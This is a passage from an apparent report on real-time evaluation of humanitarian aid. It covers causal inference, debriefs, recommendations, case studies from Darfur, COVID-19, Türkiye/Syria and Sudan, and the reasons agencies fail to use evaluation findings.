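Causes are harder to establish. The usual way to measure an effect is to compare people who received help with similar people who did not. In an emergency, it would be unethical to hand out tents by lottery, and it is rare to find groups that differ only by chance in whether they received aid. If aid reached only the villages below a bridge, for example, the villages above it might also be colder and farther from a clinic. Often there is also no baseline data on how people were doing before the aid arrived. Evaluators of relief work therefore tend to ask whether an agency contributed to a change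 alongside other causes.

Evaluators can still answer some causal questions. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues describe eight strategies from the evaluator Jane Davidson, and a small team can use several of them in a few days. The team can ask people who saw the cause take effect, check that the timing fits, and trace the supposed mechanism step by step. If food prices in a market fall as soon as an agency announces a distribution, and the traders say they cut prices because of the announcement, the evaluators have good grounds for believing them after ruling out other explanations.

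In the valley, the evaluators can explain why the upper villages have no tents, because they can check each of the few steps in the explanation: the lorries are too heavy, nobody arranged other transport, and nobody registered the families. They can't determine whether tents have reduced pneumonia in the lower villages, because blankets, clinics and the weather also affect it.

*Real-time Evaluation*, a short guide by INTRAC (2017), a non-profit that trains civil society organisations, says RTEs have less obvious need for rigorous findings than for quick and cheap ones, because they are about immediate learning. But how rigorous the findings need to be depends on what the agency would do with them. Sending mules up the hill costs little and can be reversed if the families turn out to have tents after all. A recommendation to stop using tents altogether would affect thousands of people in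 midwinter, and two weeks of interviews would be weak support for it.

### Feedback halfway through

Between the two site visits, the team presents its first findings to the country staff. According to a working paper also called *Real-Time Evaluation*, by Patricia Rogers (2020), debriefs in conventional evaluations tend to focus on whether the evaluators collected their data accurately. In an RTE, staff may also help interpret the evidence and work out what to do about it.

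Cosgrave and colleagues provide a checklist for the meeting. The evaluators begin by saying where they have been, so that staff can judge whether the route has biased the findings. They admit that mistakes are likely in such a short time and thank staff in advance for corrections. Then they present the findings and ask staff to point out errors of fact and errors of analysis separately. Afterwards they correct their notes and, if necessary, change their plans for the second half of the visit.

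At the tent agency, the logistics manager objects that army helicopters have already taken tents to two of the five villages. The evaluators should welcome this objection but check it, since their finding reflects badly on the logistics department. They can ask the army for its records and look for people from those villages during the second site visit. If the manager is right, the recommendation will cover only three villages, and the team still has to find out about one of them, which it has neither seen nor heard about. Meanwhile, the manager can send mules to the two villages that the team did see, without waiting for a report.

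The meeting also gives staff a chance to talk the evaluators out of an unwelcome finding. Under the standard terms of reference that Cosgrave and colleagues propose, the advisory group in the country can comment on the evaluation but can't direct it or edit the report. This rule protects the text, but it does less to protect evaluators from pressure if they depend on the same people for transport and lodging, or hope for another contract.

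Evaluators shouldn't wait for a meeting to report very serious problems. If they found signs that someone was selling the tents, the standard terms would require them to tell the evaluation manager and the advisory group immediately.

### Recommendations and the draft

By the end of the second site visit, the spreadsheet may contain dozens of possible recommendations. Cosgrave and colleagues limit these to five to ten for the country office and another five to ten for headquarters, each set in order of priority. Longer lists are harder to follow up, and each item is less likely to reach the person who could act on it. Each recommendation should state what to do, where, who should do it and by when. Their own example from India has a deadline but assigns the task only to "the agency", so possibly no one will do it.

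This creates an ethical problem, because evaluators who notice something wrong ought to report it even if it doesn't make the top ten. They can group several small steps under a general recommendation, or put minor technical points in an annex. Cosgrave and colleagues illustrate the annex with a Danish evaluation in Angola, which listed school desks that would soon start to wobble and then a cracked roof truss in the same school that might eventually collapse. The desks belong in an annex, but the roof truss is too serious to put there, which is a good argument for ranking problems by the harm they could do rather than by how technical they are.

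Evaluators can also give advice in conversation. Cosgrave and colleagues imagine a team that can't stop community leaders from adding relatives to the relief list. An evaluator might mention that people in Malawi solved the same problem by asking the leaders, the other men, and the women to each draw up a list. Anyone on all three lists received aid, and people discussed the remaining names. Advice like this reaches the right person immediately, though someone should write it down for that person's successor.

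Some teams report only their conclusions and let the staff decide what to do, since outsiders are often better at seeing a problem but insiders know which solutions are possible. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues report that this is rare, because few agencies have a system for turning conclusions into action. As a compromise, the team can draft recommendations and revise them with the staff, who would know, for instance, whether mules are available to hire.

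The evaluators should hold this discussion at their last meeting in the country. They may warn the head of office about a sensitive finding beforehand, but they should still raise it in front of everyone so that nothing in the written report comes as a surprise.

By then most of the report should be written. The evaluators start on the outline and the background chapter in their first days and add findings as the spreadsheet grows, because three days at the end are too few to write it all. UNHCR prefers reports of about 6,000 words for immediate circulation, while an ordinary evaluation report has 12,000 to 20,000. Cosgrave and colleagues advise leaving the executive summary out of the draft the team hands over, so that busy managers have to comment on the whole report.

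## How real-time evaluations have worked in practice

In the hypothetical evaluation in Pakistan, two people found the villages without tents and told the logistics manager while there was still time to hire mules. Real teams have often arrived later, with more questions to answer, and met staff who did not want them there.

### Forty-four evaluations from 2000 to 2010

The best general evidence comes from Krueger and Sagmeister, who read 44 reports on RTEs carried out between 2000 and 2010 (probably 43, because their list includes an evaluation from Darfur twice) and interviewed seven people with RTE experience. They picked reports that influential agencies had made public, so the sample doesn't represent all RTEs. UNHCR and the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) account for 20 of the 44. The review is mostly critical, even though at least four of the seven interviewees had helped to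 write evaluations in the sample and two worked at Krueger and Sagmeister's own institute.

Many of the evaluations came late. Thirteen took place two to four months into the response, six after five or six months, and seven after one to three years. Krueger and Sagmeister say that most were early, but 13 is only half of the 26 evaluations counted here and less than a third of the whole sample. About a third of the evaluations took place towards the end of the programme. A short programme may be nearly over after four months, so even an early evaluation can come too late to change much.

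Real-time evaluations often started later than agencies had planned because recruiting a team or settling the design took too long. Krueger and Sagmeister quote a complaint about "wrong time evaluations" from a 2007 report on Mozambique. Some teams that arrived late looked for lessons for future operations rather than the current one. That was sensible, but an ordinary evaluation could have done the same.

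The evaluations also took longer than the guides suggest. They lasted from one week to a year and a half, and most took between four and 15 weeks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) ran the longest, while UNHCR completed some very quickly. An evaluation that starts three months after a disaster and takes 15 weeks delivers its report in the seventh month. Most agencies held debriefings or workshops, so staff usually heard the findings before the evaluation ended, and the delay was somewhat shorter than its full length.

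Krueger and Sagmeister are most critical of the questions agencies set for evaluators. Agencies said they wanted a light, quick exercise, but wrote terms of reference that covered long-term strategy, results in each sector and sometimes impact, far more than a small team can assess in a few weeks.

They also worry that agencies will run RTEs instead of fuller evaluations because RTEs are cheaper. Polastro (2014), in *Evaluating Humanitarian Action in Real Time*, puts the cost of a single-agency RTE at 12,000 to 70,000 US dollars and that of a joint one at 70,000 to 150,000. These sums are small compared with the cost of a relief operation. However, Buchanan-Smith and Morrison-Métois saw no sign that quick reviews had displaced full evaluations in the response to COVID-19.

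Readers of the 44 reports usually can't tell how good the evidence was. Only the Mozambique report described its methods in much detail. One interviewee said that agencies sometimes ask evaluators to cut "boring methodology sections" to keep a report short. More than two-thirds of the teams tried to hear from people receiving aid, from about a dozen people in Georgia to several hundred in Mozambique. But only the Mozambique and Haiti reports properly explained where and how the team had met or chosen these people. Readers of the other reports can't check whether the evaluators visited only places that were easy to reach.

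Krueger and Sagmeister want agencies to use RTEs for their own learning and advise against publishing the results automatically. Staff may well be franker about their mistakes if donors won't read about them. But their review depended on published reports, and if every agency followed this advice, no outsider could repeat the review. Its sample may also be skewed, because agencies could have withheld their quickest and most informal RTEs, or their most embarrassing ones. The unpublished RTEs could therefore be better or worse than the published ones.

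The review could not establish whether agencies carried out the recommendations, which is the most important thing to know about a method meant to change an operation. Reading more evaluation reports would not settle this, because evaluators normally finish writing before managers have done much about the findings. There were some signs of follow-up. UNICEF held a workshop a few months after one evaluation. FAO published a management response, a written reply stating which recommendations it accepts, who will act and by when. IASC and IFRC drew up tables of recommendations and replies. Any of these could have led to changes, but managers can also reply to recommendations without acting on them.

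### Darfur, 2005

In *The utilisation of evaluations* (2006), Sandison went back to ask what had happened after the report of a joint real-time evaluation in Darfur, the region of western Sudan where war had displaced much of the population.

The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator commissioned the evaluation, and OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, managed it. Because the team had to leave quickly, the Coordinator asked OCHA's headquarters to draft the terms of reference. Headquarters sent the draft to the heads of the IASC agencies and finalised it without really involving staff in Darfur.

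Under the terms of reference, the evaluators were supposed to help field staff improve their work immediately, which requires quick feedback and close attention to a few practical problems. They were also supposed to provide lessons for senior managers at headquarters, who wanted a comprehensive report. The terms included most of the criteria usual in an ex-post evaluation. The team also tried to respond to new needs in the field, and ended up covering subjects as far apart as water quality and the role of the UN Security Council.

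The evaluators arrived while agencies were rapidly expanding their operations and were very short of staff. OCHA had received 175 visiting delegations in the previous 18 months, about one every three days, and busy officials may not have seen why this one was different. The agencies "needed staff, not scrutiny", in a phrase Sandison quotes. The team visited more than once and tried to be flexible, but staff had little time for it and felt that the evaluators were "dipping in and out" without getting deeper into the problems.

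Field staff also thought that the real purpose was upward accountability to funders and headquarters. They had grounds to think so, because donors had criticised the response and the report was going to be public. According to OCHA's own paper on the lessons of the exercise, which Sandison cites, agencies feared that publicity about gaps in the response would destroy donors' confidence, and they already saw low funding as a main obstacle to improving the response. An agency in this position has a motive to keep evaluators away from its worst problems, which are the ones evaluators most need to find.

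Nobody had the authority to insist on changes. The Coordinator had commissioned the evaluation but did not directly manage the UN agency heads in Khartoum. The senior humanitarian official in the country had authority over the agencies, but it was contested, particularly for the non-governmental ones. A learning group at headquarters oversaw the evaluation, but its members did not make the decisions, and the body representing non-governmental organisations in the group could not tell those organisations what to do in Darfur.

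At first OCHA relied on a table that listed the recommendations and who should act on them, and follow-up was weak. OCHA's paper concludes that the Coordinator, OCHA and the IASC did not get full cooperation from the field, but also did not insist on a more rigorous response.

Later OCHA recruited an experienced monitoring and evaluation specialist to work on follow-up full time from Sudan. The specialist concentrated on system-wide problems and turned the recommendations that were still relevant into a tool for managers. Some recommendations were no longer relevant, which suggests that the delay had made the evaluation less useful. OCHA's headquarters staff came to regard the post as essential and planned to fill it earlier in future evaluations. Sandison does not report which changes in Darfur resulted from the specialist's work.

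The case rests on eight interviews: five with OCHA staff, one with a donor and two with the evaluators. No one from the other agencies under evaluation was interviewed, so the views of most field workers come second-hand. OCHA had managed the exercise, so it also had some interest in blaming the agencies' lack of commitment. But its paper criticises headquarters too, which makes the account more credible.

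Sandison doubts that asking the field to write the terms would have worked for OCHA. So many agencies were involved that reaching agreement would have caused a long delay, and the overstretched staff might have chosen not to have an evaluation. Sandison tentatively concludes that a joint RTE is "an incompatible composite of evaluation types", because it has to start fast and also needs the full involvement of many organisations.

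Sandison suggests spending the whole first visit designing the evaluation with the main people in the field. This requires more than one visit, but the team in Darfur was going to make several anyway, so it might have been worth trying there. The agencies could have dropped the questions they had no use for, though nobody would have gained more authority over the agencies.

MSF Holland, a branch of Médecins Sans Frontières, had a different problem with an ordinary evaluation of its medical and nutrition work in Darfur, also in 2005. Its headquarters in Amsterdam wrote the terms of the evaluation and then asked field staff for suggestions. The evaluation was so late that the programme was close to ending. MSF Holland still used the report to support a view it already held about its nutrition work, but the people running the programme in Darfur saw little value in the report.

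### Lighter reviews during COVID-19

By 2020 several agencies had stopped calling their quick exercises "evaluations", and some aid workers had come to see RTEs as too rigid. Then the pandemic stopped most travel. Agencies had to change their programmes in dozens of countries at once, and their staff were under great strain. According to Buchanan-Smith and Morrison-Métois, IFRC and the aid agency World Vision decided their normal rules for RTEs would not work.

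A wide range of exercises followed, from one-hour discussions to evaluations lasting many months. Buchanan-Smith and Morrison-Métois call all of these, along with conventional RTEs, real-time learning. Agencies designed most of the new exercises for their own staff rather than for donors. They valued staff participation more than independence, and they could keep the results internal.

In June and July 2020, Oxfam International put together a team of 11 of its own staff, the largest it had ever used for a real-time review, including technical specialists and people with expertise in gender and political influencing. The team examined almost every part of the response, from the choice of whom to help to fundraising and staff welfare, and compared the work with eight benchmarks Oxfam had set for its reviews. Team members held online discussions of two to three hours with colleagues in country,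 regional and global offices. They then held an online "Day of Reflection" with staff to check the findings and agree on an action plan. Oxfam usually follows up on such plans in the regular meetings of the people managing the response.

World Vision gave more of the work to its country offices. Staff in 42 countries took part in online workshops lasting three to five hours, which went roughly like this:

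1. Small groups drew a timeline of the response, with its milestones, obstacles and changes of plan.
2. They looked at the results of a survey of staff and partner organisations.
3. They rated the response as very good, good, fair or poor on five criteria, such as its relevance and its internal coordination.
4. They agreed an action plan for the areas they had rated fair or poor.

Each office wrote a report of three to five pages. Regional offices used these reports, and a central team combined them with other evidence. An outside consultant helped with this and interviewed some people who might speak more openly to an outsider.

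This was a cheap way to reach 42 countries, and the people who agreed the action plan were often those who would have to carry it out. But they were also assessing their own work. A low rating meant more work for an exhausted team, so they must have been strongly tempted to choose "good". The staff survey gave some protection against this, since people could answer it without their colleagues watching. What Oxfam's internal team learned stayed within the organisation, but the team had a similar difficulty because a junior employee might not want to criticise a manager to one of that manager's peers.

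Other agencies kept some independence. Because some of the issues were controversial, the Norwegian and Danish Refugee Councils each hired an external consultant who already knew the organisation. One interviewee thought that an external person could "say some of the uncomfortable things". Hiring such a consultant seems a reasonable compromise for an agency that can't send a team.

Agencies differed in how much they published. World Vision released a general report in 2021, and Oxfam translated its findings into several languages, but War Child Holland kept the final report of one review internal. The consultant had been unable to visit any projects, so the report labelled some points as "impressions" that lacked enough evidence. That honesty might have been harder in a report for donors, but keeping the report internal meant outsiders could not find out what the impressions were or whether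 the agency had looked into them.

Agencies chose to give up independence and publication, but they lost most of their contact with aid recipients because of the pandemic. World Vision consulted more than 1,600 community members in six countries in September 2020 and still warned against generalising from their answers. Many other exercises reached few or no aid recipients. Their reports may be a good guide to whether headquarters supported its country offices, but they are a poor guide to whether the aid reached the right families.

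The reviews revealed distress among staff that a conventional evaluation might have missed. Some staff broke down in interviews while describing the pressure they had been under, and several reviews led their organisations to provide support. The consultants who evaluated the World Food Programme (WFP) received training in interviewing people who might be traumatised.

Buchanan-Smith and Morrison-Métois are enthusiastic about the new methods, but their 14 interviews were with evaluation managers and evaluators who had been actively involved in using them. They did not interview the managers who were supposed to use the findings, so the paper is better evidence of how agencies ran these exercises than of what the agencies changed afterwards. One manager said "there were some things we were able to do immediately", but did not say what they were.

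The Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money for 14 British charities, had the most promising arrangement for follow-up. In late 2020, before the second phase of spending from DEC's COVID-19 appeal, outside evaluators reviewed the charities' work in seven countries. The charities then had to answer written questions from DEC about how they were using the lessons in that second phase. A good answer doesn't prove that a charity changed anything, but DEC asked while each charity was deciding how to spend the next part of the money, and it would have been awkward to admit ignoring the findings.

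### The earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria and the war in Sudan

The large independent evaluations of recent years have been much slower than an RTE. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes struck near the border between Türkiye and Syria. Eight days later, the Emergency Relief Coordinator activated an emergency response across the whole aid system, according to WFP's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Earthquakes*. The terms of reference for a joint evaluation, IASC's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation (IAHE) of the collective response to the Earthquakes* (2024), appeared 13 months after the disaster, at about the time a finished report would have been due under the agencies' 2014 guidelines.

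The evaluators began collecting data in August 2024. IASC's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Earthquakes in Syria* (2025), a one-page summary, came out a year later, two and a half years after the earthquakes.

One of the most serious findings in IASC's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Earthquakes* (2025) was that governments failed to send urban search and rescue teams to the areas of Syria outside government control, and that people suffered and died unnecessarily as a result. According to its annexes, the evidence for this is strong, and communities believed the UN had failed them.

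A faster evaluation would not have saved these people, because someone trapped under a collapsed building can usually survive only for days, and even a prompt RTE arrives after several weeks. The finding can only help in the next earthquake, and only if governments act on it, since aid agencies had little influence over governments, according to the annexes. But other decisions, such as where to send aid during the first winter, remain open for months, and a report after two and a half years is far too late for those.

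The war in Sudan began in April 2023 and has lasted so long that even slow evaluations have been completed while the humanitarian response was still running. UNHCR (2025) examined the agency's own response in Sudan and three other countries, both to judge it and to find ways to improve it. WFP's evaluation covered eight countries and was also meant to provide lessons for the continuing response. An outside team wrote the full report, WFP (2026).

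| Evaluation | Start of the crisis | Period covered | Date of report | Time since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IASC, earthquakes | February 2023 | February 2023 to August 2024 | August 2025 | 30 months |
| UNHCR, Sudan | April 2023 | July 2023 to June 2024 | March 2025 | 23 months |
| WFP, Sudan | April 2023 | April 2023 to August 2025 | March 2026 | 35 months |

Some of the findings on Sudan appeared in time for managers to use them in planning the next year's work. A brief WFP (2026) issued in May concludes that it was too early to scale back operations overall, but that WFP could begin to move from emergency assistance towards helping people withstand future shocks.

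Some findings came too late to use. The evaluators found that poor preparation and an aversion to risk had made the World Food Programme (WFP) less efficient early in the crisis, and that it had then gradually improved. WFP had therefore partly corrected the problem before anyone published a report on it. Evaluators visiting in the summer of 2023 might have helped it improve sooner, although the fighting would have made their visit dangerous and perhaps impossible.

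In a crisis as long as this one, an ordinary evaluation can serve some of the purposes of an RTE, but it can't help with the first months, when agencies choose partners and set up supply routes that may last for years. For that period, UNHCR relies on its internal three-month review.

### Findings that agencies used in time

UNICEF's evaluation of its work in Sudan is the clearest documented example of an agency saying that findings changed an operation still under way. Kolok (2025), in *Listening in crisis*, describes how UNICEF commissioned independent evaluators after declaring its highest level of emergency in 2023. UNICEF had lost its national office in Khartoum and moved its staff elsewhere, but the evaluators still reached some of the least accessible regions, including Central Darfur and South Kordofan, and spoke to people there.

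The evaluators found that UNICEF's response in Sudan was neglecting adolescents and children with disabilities, and recommended giving them priority. They also recommended that UNICEF work more closely with local organisations, which could reach places UNICEF could not, and invest in them instead of treating them as contractors. They advised UNICEF to coordinate its different kinds of aid better and take the conflict into account when designing programmes. According to Kolok, these recommendations helped UNICEF adjust its work in Sudan and directly strengthened several areas of it.

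This is good news if it is right, but the account has weaknesses. Kolok is a communication officer in UNICEF's evaluation office, and the article does not call the exercise an RTE. It lists the recommendations but no resulting changes. A convincing record would show when the evaluators reported that children with disabilities were missing out, what managers decided, and how many more of these children UNICEF reached afterwards. For the tent agency in Pakistan, two dated entries would be enough, one for the evaluators' report of the empty villages and one, a week later, for the first mules setting off with tents.

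The article's firmest claim is that the findings fed into UNICEF's 2026 to 2028 programme for Sudan, which Sheldon Yett, who heads UNICEF's work in the country, confirms. The evaluation was therefore used during the crisis, though for slower decisions than what to change in next week's deliveries. The country office has also begun to consider "more agile processes" for future evaluations, which suggests that its staff found this one rather cumbersome.

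Buchanan-Smith and Morrison-Métois describe a smaller example from the pandemic. After a quick review of UNICEF's work in Asia and the Pacific, evaluators checked the findings and recommendations at a meeting of all staff. The regional office then set up a group to act on them, which made somebody responsible for follow-up. Their paper does not report whether the group improved the aid people received.

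The joint RTE in Mozambique in 2007, after floods and a cyclone, had several advantages over the one in Darfur, including that the request came from the field. Polastro says staff usually welcome an evaluation that starts this way because they believe it can help them. The joint RTE on displaced people in Pakistan in 2010 also began in the field, although in 2003 Sandison had found no RTEs that had started this way.

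In Mozambique the Emergency Relief Coordinator also monitored the recommendations closely, using a table to check how agencies there were applying lessons about UN reforms. This was better follow-up than OCHA first managed in Darfur. But Polastro, who helped write both the Mozambique and the Pakistan evaluations, does not say what the agencies did differently as a result.

RTEs have had a clearer effect on the aid system as a whole. IASC sent evaluators to Haiti three months after the earthquake of January 2010, and again about two years later. Another joint RTE examined the response to the 2010 floods in Pakistan. Polastro reports that failings in these two responses, well documented by RTEs, led the heads of the UN agencies to adopt reforms called the Transformative Agenda. The reforms came too late for most people in Haiti and Pakistan who had needed help in 2010. They also introduced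 the internal reviews that soon replaced joint RTEs.

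## Why aid agencies leave findings unused

The RTEs in Haiti and Pakistan contributed to reforms of the whole aid system. But managers who ask whether anyone used an evaluation usually mean whether the agency did what the evaluators recommended. Sandison, whose 2006 study included the Darfur evaluation, found this kind of use the least likely.

### What counts as use

Evaluators call it instrumental use when an agency acts directly on findings or recommendations. An evaluation can also influence people less directly, or have no good effect. The table applies Sandison's categories to the hypothetical tent agency in Pakistan, whose evaluators found that families above a weak bridge had no tents.

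| Category | Meaning | At the tent agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental use | The agency acts directly on the findings | The logistics manager reads the recommendation and hires mules |
| Conceptual use | The findings gradually change how people think | Nobody hires mules, but after several similar reports the agency starts to plan deliveries around need instead of roads |
| Process use | People learn from taking part, whatever the findings | The drivers and the logistics manager compare notes for the first time, and go on doing so every week |
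| Legitimising use | The findings support a view that someone already held | A manager who has wanted mules since October uses the report to get the money |
| Ritual use | The agency evaluates only because it has to | A donor's contract requires an evaluation, so the agency sends off the report and forgets it |
| Misuse | Someone suppresses or distorts the findings | The head of office persuades the evaluators to leave out the upper villages |
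| Non-use | The agency ignores the findings | The report arrives in April, when the families have already moved down the valley |

Real cases are harder to classify. The British charity CAFOD changed its policies considerably after a review of its emergency work in 2005. It is hard to call this instrumental use, because the changes had begun before the review and the recommendations grew out of long discussions among senior managers. During the review, staff also realised they had signed up to a new policy without understanding what it would mean for their departments, which is an example of process use. In Niger, four agencies jointly evaluated their response to the 2005 food crisis. They found that the exercise gave them a basis for a coordination forum, although nobody took charge of the recommendations.

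Legitimising use can look like misuse, but it requires that the evaluators reached their conclusion independently. A study of ten MSF Holland evaluations, cited by Sandison, found that the organisation often used them to end an internal argument. Misuse is harder to document because those involved have reasons to hide it. A study for Sida, the Swedish aid agency, was unusually frank about the hints from which evaluators can infer what findings their client wants.

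An agency can sensibly ignore an evaluation, for instance if the evidence is poor or fighting has closed the programme. It may also have good reasons to reject a sound report's recommendations, since evaluators can correctly identify a problem and still propose the wrong solution.

Counting indirect uses makes the record of evaluation look much better, but it also makes failure hard to detect. Sandison points out that a poor evaluation could escape criticism on the grounds that its influence was diffuse. The narrower definition, which counts only direct use, is more relevant to an RTE, because a change in the agency's thinking three years later doesn't help a family that needs a tent now.

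### Bahr el Gazal and the information centres

In 1999 the consultancy Valid International evaluated MSF Holland's feeding programme in Bahr el Gazal, in what is now South Sudan. MSF took a medical approach, with expatriate staff running centralised feeding centres. The evaluators recommended involving the community more and understanding local cultures better.

Many people in MSF Holland rejected the evaluation, and it changed little at the time. The recommendations conflicted with the organisation's ethos, and senior managers saw that the findings might damage its reputation as a leader in nutrition. Also, nobody had yet fully developed a community-based approach that MSF could have adopted.

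The evaluation nevertheless started a debate inside MSF Holland that was still going on when Sandison wrote. Meanwhile, Valid International developed an alternative, Community-Based Therapeutic Care, which treats most malnourished children at home. This approach influenced most of the major agencies, including other branches of MSF, and through them MSF Holland.

Sandison treats this as a case of conceptual use, and it probably did more good than most recommendations that agencies carry out promptly. The report had this effect partly because the evaluators spent years developing and promoting their idea, which few consultants can do after submitting a report.

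In 2004 the American and British governments commissioned an evaluation of the humanitarian information centres, which OCHA ran to supply aid agencies with maps and data. The two donors learned little new from it, but they valued it as independent confirmation and as a reference document.

OCHA, which would have had to make most of the changes, did little with the evaluation. About 18 months later, a new manager organised a review of the centre in Pakistan, and the reviewers found that earlier lessons had been "only minimally implemented". The donors did use the evaluation, so it would have looked like a success if Sandison had interviewed only them.

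### Management responses and action tables

Many agencies require a management response, often an action table, to turn recommendations into action. One row of the tent agency's table might commit the logistics manager to sending tents to the upper villages by 10 December. Someone then has to check in December whether the tents were sent.

Agencies often don't follow up on evaluations. Sandison's survey suggested that half of the evaluators' clients rarely or never set up any follow-up. None of the evaluators interviewed for the case studies knew what the agency had done with their work.

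Three of the four agencies in the case studies used a table of recommendations, but Sandison found little evidence on whether tables help. A table covering scores of recommendations and many organisations soon becomes too long to name a person in every row. Managers and evaluators who only exchange written comments can also dispute a recommendation indefinitely without anyone acting on it.

A table also splits a problem among departments. This makes clear who has to do what, but it can end the joint discussion that a larger change needs. At the tent agency, the logistics department would handle the mules and the registration team would make an extra visit to the hills, but nobody would be responsible for asking why both had planned everything around the road.

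When managers accept a recommendation, that is weak evidence that they will act on it. WFP's *Review of the implementation of recommendations from thematic evaluations* covered 65 recommendations from ten global evaluations published between 2016 and 2020. Managers agreed with 54, partly agreed with 11 and rejected none. Some of these recommendations were presumably very good, but managers may also find it easier to accept a recommendation and do nothing than to explain why they disagree.

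### How much WFP carried out

The most encouraging figure in Sandison's study is that WFP had carried out or started on 88% of its evaluators' recommendations. WFP (2005) took 394 recommendations from 26 evaluations that its board had received between 2000 and 2002. In mid-2004 consultants asked the managers responsible what had become of them. The managers reported that they had fully carried out 54% and were working on 34%, and that the remaining 12% were delayed, stopped or rejected. (The document is unclear about whether the 88% refers to all the recommendations or only to the 95% that managers had accepted. If it refers to the accepted ones, the share of the total is about 84%.)

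The consultants also phoned 12 of the management units and visited seven. They found that managers had started on some recommendations only when the questionnaire reminded them. In other cases, another WFP initiative had required the same action, or staff had thought of it without knowing about the recommendation. The 88% therefore shows how often WFP was doing what evaluators had recommended, whether or not the evaluation was the reason.

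Managers thought that 63% of the actions had improved performance, but they nearly always relied on intuition rather than monitoring data. The consultants also checked the plans for later projects and found 65% of the accepted recommendations in them. This is stronger evidence because the consultants could read the plans themselves, though a plan doesn't show that anyone carried it out.

Of 29 delayed recommendations, 11 lacked funding and nine lacked commitment from partner organisations, so not every delay came from unwillingness. People interviewed for the study said recommendations were more likely to succeed if they needed no extra money, involved only WFP and did not imply criticism of its staff. These are only impressions, because the statistical analysis found no characteristic that made success more likely. WFP also saw a danger that evaluators who wrote only recommendations of this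 kind would avoid the difficult problems.

WFP's *Annual evaluation report for 2025* (2026) gave a completion rate of 60% for 1,000 follow-up actions due that year. This does not show that follow-up has become worse since 2004, because the newer figure counts actions rather than recommendations and leaves out unfinished work. WFP was also losing staff and money in 2025.

In WFP's *Management response to the annual evaluation report for 2025* (2026), managers acknowledged that implementation "remains uneven". They reported better results when recommendations were clear, senior leaders took an interest and evaluators talked to managers early. Sandison gave much the same advice twenty years earlier, so the main obstacle can't be that agencies don't know what helps.

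### Four groups of causes

Sandison groups the reasons findings go unused into the quality of the evaluation, relationships between evaluators and users, the organisation itself, and outside pressure. The evidence is varied but rather thin. Sandison reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 45 evaluators, evaluation managers and users, and read 30 terms of reference. Nineteen evaluation managers and 27 evaluators answered a survey. The four case studies came from agencies that volunteered them and may therefore be more interested in learning than most. Sandison also regrets consulting too few field staff and senior managers, the people most often accused of ignoring evaluations.

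An evaluation's quality depends on its timing as well as its report. MSF Holland left several evaluations unused because it had already made the decisions they were meant to inform. Evaluators described the time they had to prepare as "ludicrous", and some had read their terms of reference on the plane. Recommendations often came as long lists with no order of priority and no named person to carry them out. Senior managers often became involved only when they received the report, so they had no time to get used to any large changes it recommended and were more likely to reject them or postpone them indefinitely.

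Users minded long reports and jargon more than weak methods, so a clear report with poor evidence may have more influence than a dull one with good evidence.

Of the 30 terms of reference, 22 combined two purposes, usually judging the programme and helping the organisation learn. Sandison saw little sign that agencies designed evaluations differently for different purposes. Some terms of reference also described an evaluation as "learning" when its main aim was to judge, which gave staff good reason to distrust later evaluations.

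People take criticism more easily from someone they trust, but some staff saw evaluators as a nuisance or as mainly concerned with their own reputations. They complained that evaluators presented solutions as new when staff had already suggested them or put them into practice. Some field workers also resented the consultants' fees. More contact would help. Sandison cites research on Canadian public administration in which close links between researchers and policy-makers were among the best predictors of whether research was used. But an evaluator who gets too close to the staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

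Staff turnover prevents agencies from carrying out some of the recommendations they accept. A manager may agree to a change in March and leave in June, and the successor may never hear of it. WFP's consultants suggested that departing country directors list unfinished recommendations in their handover notes.

Pressure to spend can also discourage managers from acting on findings. Managers at Sida had to spend their budgets each year or face criticism and cuts. Good projects often could not absorb the money fast enough, so managers funded badly prepared ones. Following an evaluator's recommendation to slow down would have put next year's budget at risk. Heavy workloads make this worse, because a busy manager can leave an evaluation unread without immediate consequences.

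Managers may also fear for the agency's reputation or for their own careers. *Using Evaluation for a Change* (Hallam and Bonino 2013), a later ALNAP study, cites research on Britain's aid ministry, where staff avoided learning from failing projects because of the effect on their careers. It also describes a UN agency whose evaluators had reported the same weaknesses in its emergency work for more than a decade. Little happened until the problems recurred after the Haiti earthquake, when a new executive director, who had not been responsible for the old system, happened to be interested. The agency then simplified its procedures and improved the way it sent staff to emergencies.

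The last group of causes is outside the agency. A company that sells bad tents loses customers, but people who receive aid usually can't choose another supplier, and the people who pay for it seldom see the results. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2005 that donor governments treated effectiveness as only one of several considerations when deciding whom to fund. Donors also depend on agencies to deliver their aid, and share the agencies' interest in good news. Members of the public mostly give on trust, and their main worry about charities is overheads. An agency that followed a recommendation to consult more aid recipients might therefore increase the costs its supporters dislike.

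Aid recipients could provide the missing pressure, but they rarely learn what the evaluators found. Sandison found no case of a non-governmental organisation holding a public meeting with community leaders to share the findings. Such meetings can be dangerous in a war and difficult when people have scattered, but this doesn't explain why agencies so seldom even planned them.

### Fixing the error or changing the rule

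In the 1970s, the American organisational scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people notice and fix an error without questioning the goals or rules behind their work, while in double-loop learning they also change the goal or rule. A thermostat is a common illustration of single-loop learning because it turns on the heating when a room gets too cold but has no way of checking whether its set temperature is sensible.

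The tent agency fixes an error when it sends mules to the upper villages. Suppose the error arose because the agency measures success by the number of tents delivered, which rewards staff for going where lorries can go. If it keeps this measure, it will probably miss similar villages after the next earthquake. Changing the measure to the share of homeless families who have shelter would be double-loop learning.

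Hiring the mules is much easier, because one manager can do it and it fits in one row of an action table. A new measure would need the agreement of headquarters, other country offices and perhaps donors. Adopting one would also mean admitting that the agency's earlier reports of success had been misleading. Argyris thought that people in organisations become skilled at avoiding this kind of embarrassment, and so never discuss the rule causing the trouble.

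Sandison's review of earlier studies fits this account. Several of those studies found that agencies were less likely to act on findings that challenged strongly held beliefs than to make technical fixes. This is a serious problem for real-time evaluation, which is meant to question the plan, because agencies may be worst at using the findings that only an evaluation would produce.

Agencies are sometimes right to resist changing a rule. MSF Holland would have taken a considerable risk in 1999 by rebuilding its feeding programme around an approach that was still at an early stage. During an emergency, it is often best to correct the error at once and ask someone senior to reconsider the rule by a set date. But once the error has been corrected, nobody may see any need to reconsider the rule.

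### Learning and upward accountability

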